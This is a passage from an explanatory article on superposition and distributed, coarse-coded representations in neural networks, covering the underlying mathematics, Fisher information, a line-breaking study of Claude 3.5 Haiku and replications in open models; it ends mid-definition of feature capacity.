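# Superposition and distributed low-precision representations in neural networks

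## Units, features and the kinds of imprecision

A neural network passes lists of numbers through a series of layers. Each number in a layer's list belongs to one unit, also called a neuron, and each layer computes its list from the previous one by multiplying, adding and usually applying a simple nonlinear function. Researchers who look inside trained networks want to know what these numbers represent. Trained networks often use a *distributed representation*, in which each property of the input, such as being French text or showing a dog, is spread over many units instead of having its own, and each unit helps represent many properties. A layer may also represent more properties than it has units, with some interference between them, which is called *superposition*. A single unit in such a layer is a vague and ambiguous signal, but the network as a whole can still behave very precisely.

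Distributed representation became a central idea of the connectionists, who in the 1980s modelled thought with networks of simple units. Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart (1986), in *Distributed Representations*, contrasted it with schemes that give each thing one unit, and argued that it uses units more efficiently and generalises automatically. If chimpanzees and gorillas have similar patterns of activity, a fact learned about one carries over to the other. In the 2010s Mikolov and colleagues found related structure in word embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network assigns to words. Subtracting the list for "man" from the list for "king" and adding the list for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". *Zoom In* (2020), by a group at OpenAI, began a programme of tracing features and their connections inside image networks. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained very small networks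 and watched superposition appear in them, and their paper, *Toy Models of Superposition*, introduced much of the current vocabulary.

### Activations as vectors

A layer with three units produces three numbers for each input, say (7, 1, 2). That list is the layer's *activation vector*. One can picture it as an arrow in a space with one axis per unit, so the space for a layer of m units has m dimensions.

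A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents. Its *feature direction* is the arrow, here of length 1, along which the layer represents it. Suppose the layer has three features with these directions:

- the text is in French: (0.6, 0.8, 0)
- the text is a question: (0.8, −0.6, 0)
- the text mentions a dog: (0, 0, 1)

On each input every feature has a value, which measures how strongly it is present. The activation vector is the sum of the directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A French question that mentions a dog in passing might have values 5, 5 and 2, which gives

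5 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6, 0) + 2 × (0, 0, 1) = (7, 1, 2).

Unit 1 alone is not enough to tell whether the text is French, because its value of 7 mixes two features. To recover the French value, we measure how far the activation vector extends along the French direction. We do this with a projection, or dot product, multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, which gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 5. For the question feature, the projection is 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 1 = 5. With n features, values f₁ to fₙ and directions w₁ to wₙ, the activation vector is h = f₁w₁ + … + fₙwₙ, and the projection reading of feature i is wᵢ · h.

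Only the step from feature values to activations is linear here. Elhage and colleagues point out that the features are almost certainly nonlinear functions of the input. They expect features to correspond to directions mainly because a typical layer begins by taking weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs, so a unit can detect in a single step any feature that lies along a direction.

The definition of a feature is less settled. Counting any function of the input would include arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car", while counting only properties that people understand would exclude anything a protein-folding network has learned that chemists have not yet discovered. Elhage and colleagues preferred to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron, though they admitted that this is slightly circular. *Understanding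 AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, adds the causal requirement that changing the activations along a feature should change the associated behaviour.

The survey also lists features that do not lie along a straight line. Even when a feature's direction represents its meaning and its length represents its strength, this holds only within limits. In *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022) took the activations that a photograph of a cougar produced in the image classifier InceptionV1 and lengthened the vector without changing its direction. The network then classified the cougar as a cheetah. Treating features as directions is an approximation, but it is good enough that most of the theory of superposition builds on it.

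### Local, dense and sparse codes

*Sparse coding* (Foldiak and Endres, 2008) classifies codes by the fraction of units active for an average item. This fraction is easiest to see when each unit is either on or off.

A local code gives each item its own unit, so a hundred units represent a hundred items. The code is trivial to read, and several items can be present at once without confusion, but nothing learned about one item carries over to another. A dense distributed code turns on about half the units for each item. A hundred units have 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible patterns, far more than needed. However, the decoder has to look at the whole population, and two superimposed patterns are usually hard to tell apart.

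A sparse distributed code turns on only a few units per item. With 5 of 100 units active, there are about 75 million possible patterns, and two random patterns share an active unit less than a quarter of the time. Several items can therefore be present together with little interference. Foldiak and Endres regard this as a favourable compromise.

Codes that spread an object over several units can save units in two ways, which the scale from local to dense does not distinguish. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) illustrates the difference with four colours and four shapes, an example borrowed from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. Representing the sixteen combinations takes sixteen units in a local code, eight in a code with one unit per colour and one per shape (two active at a time), and four in a dense code, since 2⁴ = 16. The eight-unit code saves units by treating colour and shape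 as separate features that combine freely, so a later unit can pick out everything green. The four-unit code saves more by using every on-off pattern, but it assigns the patterns as if the sixteen combinations were unrelated, and in general no weighted sum of its units picks out green.

Olah argues that the two strategies compete for the same capacity. A layer of m on/off units has 2ᵐ patterns. If n features can occur in every possible combination, they need 2ⁿ patterns, so n cannot exceed m. To store more than m features, a layer has to rely on most combinations occurring rarely or never. This is the case when features are sparse, meaning that only a few of them are active on any one input.

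### Polysemantic neurons and overlapping directions

Many neurons in trained networks are *polysemantic*, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. Black and colleagues show one in InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles. The presence of such neurons does not prove that a layer holds more features than it has units.

Suppose a layer of two units represents two features, French along (1, 0) and dogs along (0, 1), so that each unit serves one feature. If both directions are rotated by 45 degrees, to (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71), both units respond to both features. A French text raises both units, and a mention of a dog lowers the first and raises the second. The directions are still orthogonal, since their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0. If French has value 3 and dog has value 1, the activation vector is about (1.41, 2.83), and projecting the unrounded vector onto the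 two directions returns exactly 3 and 1. The rotated layer therefore has no superposition if superposition is defined by the feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) use this rotation in their survey, *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, to explain why they choose that definition and ignore how individual units respond.

A local code that has been rotated is distributed in a sense that Olah calls trivial. In *Lecture on Distributed Representations and Coarse Coding*, Hinton compares the word "distributed" to "moving", which also needs a reference point. The rotated code is distributed relative to the neurons but local relative to the rotated axes.

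Features really overlap when their directions are not at right angles. Adding a fourth feature, "the text is about cooking", to the layer with three units forces such an overlap, because three directions at right angles already fill the three dimensions. If the cooking direction is (0, 0.6, 0.8), its dot product with the French direction is 0.48, so an English recipe with a cooking value of 5 produces a French reading of 2.4, although the text contains no French. This is called *interference*. Rotating the space cannot remove it, because rotation leaves the angles between directions unchanged. Superposition is overlap of this kind from which a decoder can still recover the features.

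Whether to expect features to line up with neurons depends on the layer. A function such as ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, acts on each unit separately and so makes the axes special. Elhage and colleagues say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. The residual stream has no privileged basis, because one could rotate the whole stream, undo the rotation in the weights that read from it, and end up with the same network. Polysemantic coordinates are therefore unsurprising there.

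Polysemantic units can also arise in ReLU layers without superposition. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a small network that multiplies two inputs. A natural method uses the identity xy = (x+y)²/4 − (x−y)²/4, with units that respond to x+y or to x−y. Each unit then responds to both inputs, even though the problem has only two dimensions. The post still attributes a substantial share of real polysemanticity to superposition, which seems a fair reading. But superposition is only one explanation for the polysemanticity researchers observe, and Barez and colleagues still class it as a hypothesis for large language models.

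### What "low precision" can mean

People call a unit imprecise for three reasons, and mixing them up causes a good deal of confusion.

A broadly tuned unit responds to a wide range of values. For example, a unit might output 1 whenever an edge in an image tilts by between 0 and 60 degrees, and 0 otherwise. The output may be perfectly reliable, but a 1 only narrows the tilt to a 60-degree range. Many such units with staggered ranges can together narrow it much further, a method called coarse coding.

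*Error in the unit's value.* The same unit might also rise by 0.3 whenever the edge is red, so its output would differ from what the tilt alone would produce. The spurious French reading of 2.4 is the same type of error, but it affects a direction rather than a single unit.

One kind of imprecision comes from storing each number in only a few bits. The two common 16-bit formats, float16 and bfloat16, use 10 and 7 bits respectively for the digits after the leading one. Both round 1.00012, a test case in *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), to exactly 1, because the next larger number is about 1.001 in float16 and 1.008 in bfloat16. *Quantization* often rounds more coarsely, to eight or four bits per number.

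A unit can have any one of these faults without the others, and fixing one may not fix another. For example, storing the activations of the English recipe with 32 bits instead of 16 would not change its French reading of 2.4.

The word "noise" needs some care, because a neuron in a brain responds somewhat differently each time the same picture appears, while an ordinary trained network with the same weights and input produces the same activations, apart from rounding. A chatbot that answers one question in two ways usually does so because its software picks each word by a weighted random draw. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that multiplying the same two large matrices a thousand times on a graphics chip, in bfloat16, gave an identical result every time. However, the number of other inputs the chip processes at the same time can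 change from run to run. That affects the order in which the chip adds numbers, and with limited digits the order affects the rounding.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured how much the activations at the end of a prompt change with the number of inputs processed together. In two language models with 8 billion parameters each, at least 99.9% of the activation vectors stayed bit-for-bit identical with 32-bit numbers. In bfloat16 the vectors moved by about 1% of their length. In float16 the shift was about eight times smaller, as expected from its three extra bits of precision (2³ = 8).

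The "noise" in a trained network is mostly error that varies from input to input. If a thousand texts are all equally French, the network's readings of how French they are will still differ, because the texts differ in other ways, such as whether they are recipes. The spread of those readings is the size of the error. Running the same text again doesn't average the error out, because the error is the same each time. Any averaging has to be across different units.

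### The averaging law

Suppose N units each estimate the same value. Their errors have typical size σ (the standard deviation) and average to zero over inputs, and they are independent, so that one unit's error carries no information about another's. The variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, adds up for independent errors, so the sum of all N errors has variance Nσ². Taking the mean divides the sum by N and its variance by N², which leaves σ²/N. The error of the mean is therefore

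σ/√N.

Averaging a hundred units with independent errors gives a tenfold gain in precision over a single unit, and another tenfold gain takes ten thousand units in total. The sum over a hundred units contains the true value a hundred times, while the errors partly cancel and grow only to about 10σ, where σ is the standard deviation of one unit's error. If the errors are not independent, averaging may not help at all. For example, if all hundred units overshoot by 0.3 on the same text, their mean does too.

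Abraham de Moivre published the square-root rule in 1730. *The Most Dangerous Equation* illustrates it with the trial of the Pyx, in which English officials have weighed samples of new coins, perhaps a hundred at a time, since 1150. They originally allowed a deviation of 1/400. If that allowance is right for a single coin, it is ten times too generous for a batch of a hundred whose errors are independent. Hinton and colleagues applied the same kind of reasoning to memory. In their account, storing an item changes a very large number of connection strengths very slightly. These changes add up when the network recalls that item but mostly cancel for unrelated items.

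## How broadly tuned units pin down a quantity

The averaging law applies when every unit estimates the same value. Many networks, including brains, instead locate a value using units that each respond to a different wide range. Place cells in the hippocampus are the standard example. Each place cell fires when the animal is in one region of its surroundings, and the cells that fire together mark where the animal is. Neuroscientists call this a *population code*. When the ranges are wide and overlap, it is also a *coarse code*. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) compares place cells with features in artificial networks.

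### Overlapping zones

Suppose three on/off units respond to the tilt of an edge. Unit A is on from 0 to 60 degrees, unit B from 20 to 80 and unit C from 40 to 100. An edge at 50 degrees turns on all three, and only tilts between 40 and 60 do that. An edge at 70 degrees turns on B and C but not A, which places it between 60 and 80. A single active unit narrows the tilt to a 60-degree range, but the three together narrow it to a 20-degree range. If their ranges sat side by side without overlapping, three units would divide the same 100 degrees into steps of about 33 degrees.

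Staggering the ranges improves precision because the pattern of active units changes whenever the tilt crosses the end of a range. Each staggered range has two ends of its own, instead of sharing them with its neighbors as it would if the ranges were laid side by side. Widening the ranges adds no ends, so in one dimension staggering can at most roughly double the precision.

Width matters more when the quantity has several dimensions. Hinton and colleagues considered a dot in a plane with circular zones scattered at random, and one unit for each zone. They measured accuracy by how often the pattern of active units changes as the dot moves straight across the plane. The pattern changes when the dot enters a zone and again when it leaves, and the dot passes through every zone whose centre lies within one radius of its path. With a hundred zones in a square of side 1, a radius of 0.1 gives about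 20 zones on the path and 40 changes, while a radius of 0.2 gives about 40 zones and 80 changes. A local code that divides the square into a 10-by-10 grid also uses a hundred units, but it has only ten different patterns along the path.

If the quantity has d dimensions and the zones have radius r, the relevant centres fill a cylinder around the path, and the cross-section of that cylinder grows as r^(d−1). So for N units

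accuracy ∝ N · r^(d−1).

An edge segment in three-dimensional space takes six numbers to describe, so doubling the radius makes the code 2⁵ = 32 times as accurate. In a local code for the same edges, accuracy grows only as the sixth root of N, so doubling the accuracy takes 64 times as many units.

A scheme that needs fewer resources uses one group of units for the horizontal position and another for the vertical. Its accuracy also grows in proportion to N, but it fails when two dots appear at once, because dots at (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) turn on the same four units as dots at (x₁, y₂) and (x₂, y₁). Units with zones in the plane avoid this *binding problem* because each responds to a combination of horizontal and vertical position.

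Wide zones cause problems when several dots lie close together. Hinton's lecture distinguishes accuracy, which is how far a point must move before the code changes, from resolution, which is how close two points can be and still be told apart. Coarse coding improves accuracy but worsens resolution, because many different arrangements of dots within the same zones turn on the same units. As a rule of thumb, Hinton and colleagues suggest making a zone about as wide as the usual distance between dots that are present together. Coarse coding therefore needs sparsity, for much the same reason as superposition does.

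They also noted that if a later layer simply adds up the effects of the active units, it will treat nearby values alike, because those values share most of their active units. That is usually fine for spatial tasks but awkward when neighbouring values call for opposite responses. Coarseness also tends to grow when coarse codes interact.

### Fisher information

Most units have graded outputs that contain errors. A unit's average output as a function of the quantity x is its *tuning curve*, written fᵢ(x) for unit i (f here stands for a curve, not a feature's value as before). Suppose unit 1 has a triangular tuning curve that peaks at 1 for a tilt of 40 degrees and falls to 0 at 20 and 60 degrees, and unit 2 has the same curve centred on 60 degrees. If there are no errors and unit 1 outputs 0.75, the tilt is either 35 or 45 degrees. If unit 2 outputs 0.25, the tilt is either 45 or 75 degrees.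 Only 45 fits both, so the two broad units together recover the tilt exactly.

Now add an error of typical size σ = 0.1 to each output. The tuning curves change by 0.05 per degree, so an error of 0.1 in one unit shifts the estimate by 2 degrees. In general a single unit locates x to within about σ divided by the slope of its curve. *Fisher information* extends this to a whole population. Its definition is the average squared rate at which the log-probability of the observed outputs changes with x. For independent, normally distributed errors of size σ it comes to

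I(x) = [f₁′(x)² + … + f_N′(x)²] / σ²,

where fᵢ′ is the slope of unit i's curve. No estimate that is right on average can have a typical error below 1/√I(x).

In the example, each unit contributes 0.05²/0.1² = 0.25 of information. One unit gives a smallest error of 2 degrees, and both together give 1/√0.5, or about 1.4. A unit contributes nothing where its curve is flat, so with smooth curves a unit at its peak is useless for small changes, and the most informative units are partway up or down their curves. If N units all have slopes of size s, the information is Ns²/σ² and the smallest error is σ/(s√N). When s = 1, this is the averaging law again. The steady growth with N depends on independent errors, and correlated noise usually limits it in recordings from brains, according to a review by Panzeri, Janotte and colleagues (2022), *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits*.

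Whether wide tuning helps depends mostly on the number of dimensions, as Zhang and Sejnowski (1999) showed in *Neuronal Tuning*. If every curve becomes twice as wide, its slopes halve, and each active unit contributes a quarter of the information. But 2^d times as many units now respond to any given value. The total is therefore proportional to

N · r^(d−2),

where r is now the width of the curves. In one dimension narrow tuning wins. In two the width makes no difference, and from three dimensions up wide tuning wins. For the six-dimensional edge, doubling the width gives 16 times the information, which cuts the error to a quarter. This is a good deal less than the factor of 32 for on/off zones, because an on/off zone has a perfectly sharp boundary however wide it is, while a graded curve gets flatter as it widens.

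Tuning curves can be too narrow as well as too broad. Eurich and Wilke (2000), in *Multidimensional Encoding Strategy of Spiking Neurons*, let the width differ between dimensions and found that the best code for one feature is narrow in that feature and broad in all the others. But the code becomes much worse when the curves are so narrow that they barely overlap. Brown and Backer (2004), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, considered quantities with a limited range. For these, narrow tuning is better in both one and two dimensions, while an intermediate width is best in three or more. In theory, then, the best units for encoding a single number have tuning curves just wide enough to overlap properly.

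### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The most detailed example of such a code in a language model comes from line breaking. Emails, source code and court rulings often break their lines at a fixed width. To predict a break, a model needs the number of characters already in the line, the width of the lines and the length of the next word. None of these is in its input, which is a list of *tokens*, or numbered chunks of text. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku computes them.

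One of their prompts has lines of at most 50 characters, and its last line has reached character 42 with the words "also called". The next word, "aluminum", would end at character 51, so the right prediction is a line break. In a companion prompt the next word is "tin", which fits because it would end at character 46. The correct answer changes between 50 and 51, and such a sharp difference between neighbouring values is hard for a coarse code to represent. Haiku nevertheless predicted the breaks with high probability by the third line on prose that the researchers rewrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters.

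The researchers first broke Haiku's activations down into features with a sparse dictionary, a learned list of directions of which only a few are active at a time. Ten of these features had smooth tuning curves over the character count. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges get wider at higher counts, as they do in biological number perception. Dictionaries of three different sizes gave very similar ranges, which is some evidence that the overlapping ranges are a property of Haiku and not an artifact of the method.

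The broadly tuned elements here are feature directions, each involving many units, rather than single neurons. For most counts, two or three of these directions are active. This is roughly the modest overlap in tuning that is best for a single number under the theory. The match is loose because the theory assumes that each unit has its own separate output, whereas these ten directions overlap.

To see the overlap, Gurnee and colleagues averaged Haiku's activation vectors after an early layer for each count from 1 to 150. Six directions account for 95% of the variance of these 150 averages, so the ten features share about six dimensions. In these dimensions, the averages lie along a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three. The curve is called a one-dimensional *manifold* because the count alone determines a point's position on it, although the curve needs the extra dimensions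 to bend in. The researchers could reconstruct the curve closely from the ten features alone, with slight kinks near each feature.

The 95% figure describes averages, and individual tokens scatter around them. The researchers trained *probes*, simple classifiers that estimate the count from the activations on a single token. At this early stage, the probes' typical (root mean squared) error was about 5 characters, which is too large to determine whether "aluminum" fits.

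Representing a count along a curve in six dimensions lets a network keep all the vectors about equally long and separate the counts by direction. On a straight line, neighbouring counts would have to be far enough apart to distinguish, so the vector for 150 would be far longer than the vector for 1. Transformers also rescale activation vectors before each layer, which removes most of the information in their length. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would separate the counts better than a curve does, but would use 150 dimensions.

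The compromise produces regular interference. Nearby counts have similar directions, counts somewhat further apart have partly opposite ones, and counts even further apart have slightly similar ones. Gurnee and colleagues call this *ringing*, after the ripples that appear when a signal loses its high frequencies. They reproduced it by taking vectors in 150 dimensions that resembled only their neighbours and reducing them to five dimensions. It also appeared in a simulation of 100 points on a sphere in six dimensions, where each point attracted its nearest neighbours and repelled the rest. Ringing therefore seems to be a normal result of representing a long scale in few dimensions.

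### Several heads, one estimate

Haiku has to compare the count with the line width, which it stores at the line-break tokens along a second curve. It does this with *attention heads*, which compare the current token with earlier ones by a dot product and copy information from those that match best. Certain heads, which the researchers call boundary heads, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. The rotation raises the cosine similarity between the best-matching count and width directions from about 0.25 to nearly 1 (1 would mean that they coincide). A boundary head therefore attends strongly to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, at any line width. If the count and width were stored along straight lines, the dot product would multiply the two numbers, so it would keep growing with both and would not peak where they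 match.

A single boundary head leaves the distance to the edge ambiguous. The first head that Gurnee and colleagues describe gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining, much as the output of 0.75 fitted both 35 and 45 degrees. Its output varies most between 0 and 10 characters remaining and again between 15 and 20. A second head varies most between 10 and 20, and a third between 5 and 15. The sum of the three outputs traces an evenly spaced curve that lies almost entirely in two dimensions, and 5 and 17 are far apart on this curve.

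A single head could not produce that curve. Its output is a weighted sum of linearly transformed inputs, so the curvature of the inputs limits the curvature of the output. Each boundary head's output lies almost along a straight line. Producing a strongly curved output takes several heads that write in different directions over different ranges.

Haiku builds the character count in the same piecemeal way. A counting head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then shifts to recent tokens. Different heads shift at different points. While a head attends only to the line break, its output favours counts between 5 and 20. Once it no longer attends to the line break, it defaults to a count of 40, the length of eight five-character tokens. It then adjusts this count down for short tokens and up for long ones.

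These are crude rules of thumb, but their sum is a good estimate. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93 (R² is the share of variance a prediction explains, so 1 is perfect). Eleven heads across the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer's heads receive the first layer's estimate along with the token lengths, and the tuning gets sharper from layer to layer. Hinton and colleagues expected coarse codes to become coarser when they interact, so the extra heads have to produce this sharpening.

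Near the end of the network, the number of characters remaining on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular sets of directions, so a flat boundary can separate the words that fit from those that don't. The researchers fitted such a boundary to average activations and tested it on real text, where it ranked a true line-break position above another position 91% of the time. Some failures come from wrong guesses about the next word rather than miscounting.

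### Interventions and "visual illusions"

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Gurnee and colleagues also changed the activations. Erasing the count directions in an early layer made Haiku's predictions much worse where the next token was a line break and had little effect elsewhere. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average vector for the true count and added the average for a different one. Making this substitution in the six dimensions alone was enough to change whether Haiku broke the line. The same kind of substitution worked for the number of characters remaining. These interventions are much stronger evidence than the probes, and they make the line-breaking study one of the better-supported accounts of a coarse code in a large model.

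The researchers also used their account to predict a failure. In git diffs, which record changes to code, the string "@@" marks a place where counting might sensibly restart, and some counting heads attend to it. They put "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt without changing the length of the line. The heads then attended partly to the "@@" instead of only to the line break, and Haiku got worse at predicting a line break. The researchers call this a visual illusion, after the drawings in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter.

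They then tried 180 different two-character strings. Most only moderately reduced the probability of a line break, which was originally 0.79. A few, mostly strings that look like code or separators, greatly reduced it. The reduction tended to be larger when the string drew more attention away from the earlier line break. Counting with many heads evidently gives little protection, because the heads all measure from that same line break, and something that displaces this reference point can cause errors in several of them at once.

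### Replications in open models

Haiku's weights are not public, but T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeated much of the analysis on models with public weights, using 1,000 web documents wrapped at 150 characters. The table gives the share of line breaks that each model predicted correctly, how well a linear probe read the position in the line at the best layer, and how much of the variance of the average activations lay in three directions.

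| Model | Line breaks predicted | Best probe R² (layer) | Variance in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 77.9% | 0.87 (11) | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5% | 0.85 (5) | 95.3% |
| Pythia-410m | 63.8% | 0.72 (6) | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 36.1% | 0.74 (3) | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 12.3–19.7% across sizes | 0.36 (6) | 78.8% |

The curve and the tiling both reappear in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The dictionary features that vary most with position include some with hill-shaped tuning curves, and the peaks of the top twenty cover almost the whole line. But the curve is simpler than Haiku's, with most of its variance in three directions instead of six. The count is also easiest to read in later layers, whereas a linear probe on Haiku reached an R² of 0.985 after an early layer. The numbers are not strictly comparable, because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used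 many.

Size explains little of the difference between models. The largest GPT-2 predicted only 19.7% of line breaks, far fewer than the smaller Pythia-410m. T-Tech suspects that GPT-2 was trained on too little text with this formatting. A model also needs more than a readable count to break lines well. The probe did slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, although the smaller model predicted far fewer line breaks. T-Tech measured correlations and did not alter the activations, so its results are stronger evidence for the geometry than for the mechanism.

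*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) also reports a helix-like representation of the count in Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers fine-tuned the model directly towards an ideal helix, which then accounted for 93% of the variance across individual tokens. They suggest using the helix as a training target to improve line breaking.

Results for other ordered quantities are more mixed. Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, tested two Gemma-2 models and Qwen3-4B on bracket depth, Python indentation, position in a table, and the order of magnitude of numbers. For bracket depth and table columns, one direction accounted for more than 90% of the variance of the averages. Indentation took two or three directions in the Gemma models, and table rows took between one and four depending on the model. Orders of magnitude took four or five directions, had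 no clear ordering along them, and showed erratic tuning curves.

Bassi and Tomar count bracket depth as a success, with features tiling the scale as place cells tile space, but the evidence is weaker than that suggests. In Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical and only depth 0 stands apart, which looks more like a detector for being inside brackets than a scale of depth. Their bracket probes were also right on at least 99% of the training examples but only 53% to 57% of new ones.

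In Qwen3-4B, some heads strongly rotate the indentation averages while keeping them in order, as Haiku's boundary heads do with character counts. Heads in the Gemma models do this much less. No ready-made sparse dictionary existed for Qwen3-4B, so Bassi and Tomar could not check whether it also has tiled features. In all three models, swapping three directions between tokens with different values ruined the probes' readings, while swapping random directions usually had almost no effect. This shows where the information is, but Bassi and Tomar did not test whether the models' own predictions depend on it.

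## Storing more features than dimensions and reading them back

The codes in the previous section spread one quantity over several units or directions. A layer also has to hold many unrelated features, such as French text, questions, dogs and recipes, and it may hold more features than it has dimensions. How well this works depends on how much the feature directions overlap, how many features are active at once, and how the values are read back.

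### A definition with two conditions

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, say that a set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- *Interference:* every feature in the set has a direction that overlaps with another's, so that their dot product is not zero.
- *Recoverability:* a single decoder recovers every feature in the set to a stated accuracy.

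They measure accuracy by R², which for a single feature is

R² = 1 − (average squared error) / (variance of the feature).

A decoder that always guesses the feature's average scores 0.

The interference condition rules out the rotated layer described earlier, whose directions are at right angles. The recoverability condition rules out directions so crowded that no procedure can separate the features. Neither condition involves the number of dimensions, and two features can overlap even in a layer with enough dimensions to keep them at right angles. Shi and colleagues therefore separately count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension, which cannot exceed 1 without overlap.

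The definition depends on which decoders are allowed. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant. Prieto and colleagues use the term *linear superposition* when such a decoder is accurate enough, and *non-linear superposition* when only a more complicated one is. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) draws a related distinction between storing features linearly, as a sum of directions, and being able to read them accurately with a linear decoder. Even a layer with a single unit can have the first property without the second, though researchers have often treated the two as one.

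### Two features on one axis

Suppose a layer with one unit has to store two on/off features, f₁ and f₂, each active with probability p independently of the other. The layer stores the first along +1 and the second along −1, so its activation is h = f₁ − f₂. This is 1 when only the first feature is active, −1 when only the second is, and 0 when neither or both are.

A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h). It is right in every case except when both features are active, because it then reads both as absent. That happens with probability p² and produces a squared error of 1 for each feature. The variance of an on/off feature is p(1 − p), so each feature has

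R² = 1 − p² / [p(1 − p)] = 1 − p/(1 − p).

When one unit stores two features, R² is 0.89 if each feature is active on a tenth of inputs and 0.99, or almost perfect, if each is active on a hundredth.

The best linear decoder reaches an R² of only 1/2. It estimates the first feature as p + h/2. With p = 0.01, the estimate is 0.51 when only the first feature is active, 0.01 when neither is, and −0.49 when only the second is. The last two estimates should both be 0, but a straight line that rises from h = 0 to h = 1 must fall by the same amount from h = 0 to h = −1. The decoder's R² is the squared correlation between f₁ and h, which equals 1/2 because each feature contributes half the variance of h. Making the features rarer does not raise R², since the signal and the interference become rare together.

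A linear probe trained on this unit would thus get a mediocre score for a feature that the next layer could read almost perfectly. Shi and colleagues conclude more generally that a low linear-probe score does not show that a feature is absent.

Sharing the unit is also better than reserving it for one feature when the features are sparse. If the layer stores only the first feature and the decoder reads the second as 0, the total squared error is p. If the features share the unit, the error is 2p², which is smaller whenever p is below 1/2. Guessing the second feature's average instead of 0 slightly reduces the error of storing only the first, which lowers the break-even point to 1/3. At p = 0.01, sharing cuts the error about fiftyfold.

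### Three features in a plane

Three directions in a plane are as far apart as possible when they are at 120 degrees to each other:

(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87).

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is −1/2. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the three readings are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. A ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so the output matches the original feature values exactly. The same is true for any positive value of a single active feature.

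If the first two features both have value 1, each lowers the other's reading by 1/2, and the readings are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. The ReLU changes the −1 to 0, so the decoder identifies the right features but halves their values. If all three features have value 1, their directions cancel and the activation vector is (0, 0), the same as when no feature is active, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

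*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with colours. The three directions stand for red, green and blue. A dark red (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon pink (1, 2/3, 2/3) produce the same activation vector, (1/3, 0), because equal amounts of the three colours cancel. If at most two of the primary colours are present, each vector corresponds to exactly one colour, but this rules out white and salmon, which need all three.

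### How many directions fit

At most m directions in m dimensions can all be at right angles to one another. If small overlaps are allowed, the maximum number of directions grows exponentially with m.

Garg and colleagues prove this with random directions. Give each direction m entries, each +1/√m or −1/√m by the toss of a coin. The dot product of two such directions is the average of m random terms that are each +1 or −1, so by the averaging law its typical size is 1/√m. Much larger overlaps are extremely rare. The probability that a given pair overlaps by more than μ is at most 2e^(−mμ²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so there must be a set of n directions in which no pair exceeds μ, as long as n is at most

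e^(mμ²/4).

With 4,096 dimensions, this guarantees room for about 28,000 directions if the maximum overlap is 0.1, and about 6 × 10¹⁷ if it is 0.2.

Some overlap is unavoidable, and there is an exact lower limit on the total. Write the dot products of all n directions, each of length 1, in an n-by-n table. The entries on the diagonal are all 1, so the table's eigenvalues sum to n. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions. The sum of the squares of all the entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues. This is smallest when the m eigenvalues are all n/m, which gives n²/m. Subtracting the n ones on the diagonal shows that the total squared overlap, counting each pair in both orders, is at least

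n(n − m)/m.

For three directions in a plane the limit is 1.5. The arrangement at 120 degrees reaches it, since six ordered pairs each contribute 1/4.

Dividing the total by the number of ordered pairs gives the *Welch bound*. At least one pair must overlap by

√[(n − m) / (m(n − 1))]

or more. This equals 1/2 for the three directions. When n is much larger than m, it is close to 1/√m, or 1/64 for a layer with 4,096 dimensions.

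Random directions come close to the limit on total overlap. Their average squared overlap is 1/m, so 100,000 random directions in 4,096 dimensions exceed the minimum by only about 4%. Their largest overlaps exceed the Welch bound but grow slowly with the number of features. According to *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a test suite for sparse autoencoders, these largest overlaps grow like √(ln n / m), and even the best placement hardly improves on this at practical widths. Going from 100,000 to 10 million features raises √(ln n / m) by only 18%.

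### Feature capacity

The limit on total overlap works like a budget, and *feature capacity* measures how much of it each feature gets. Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

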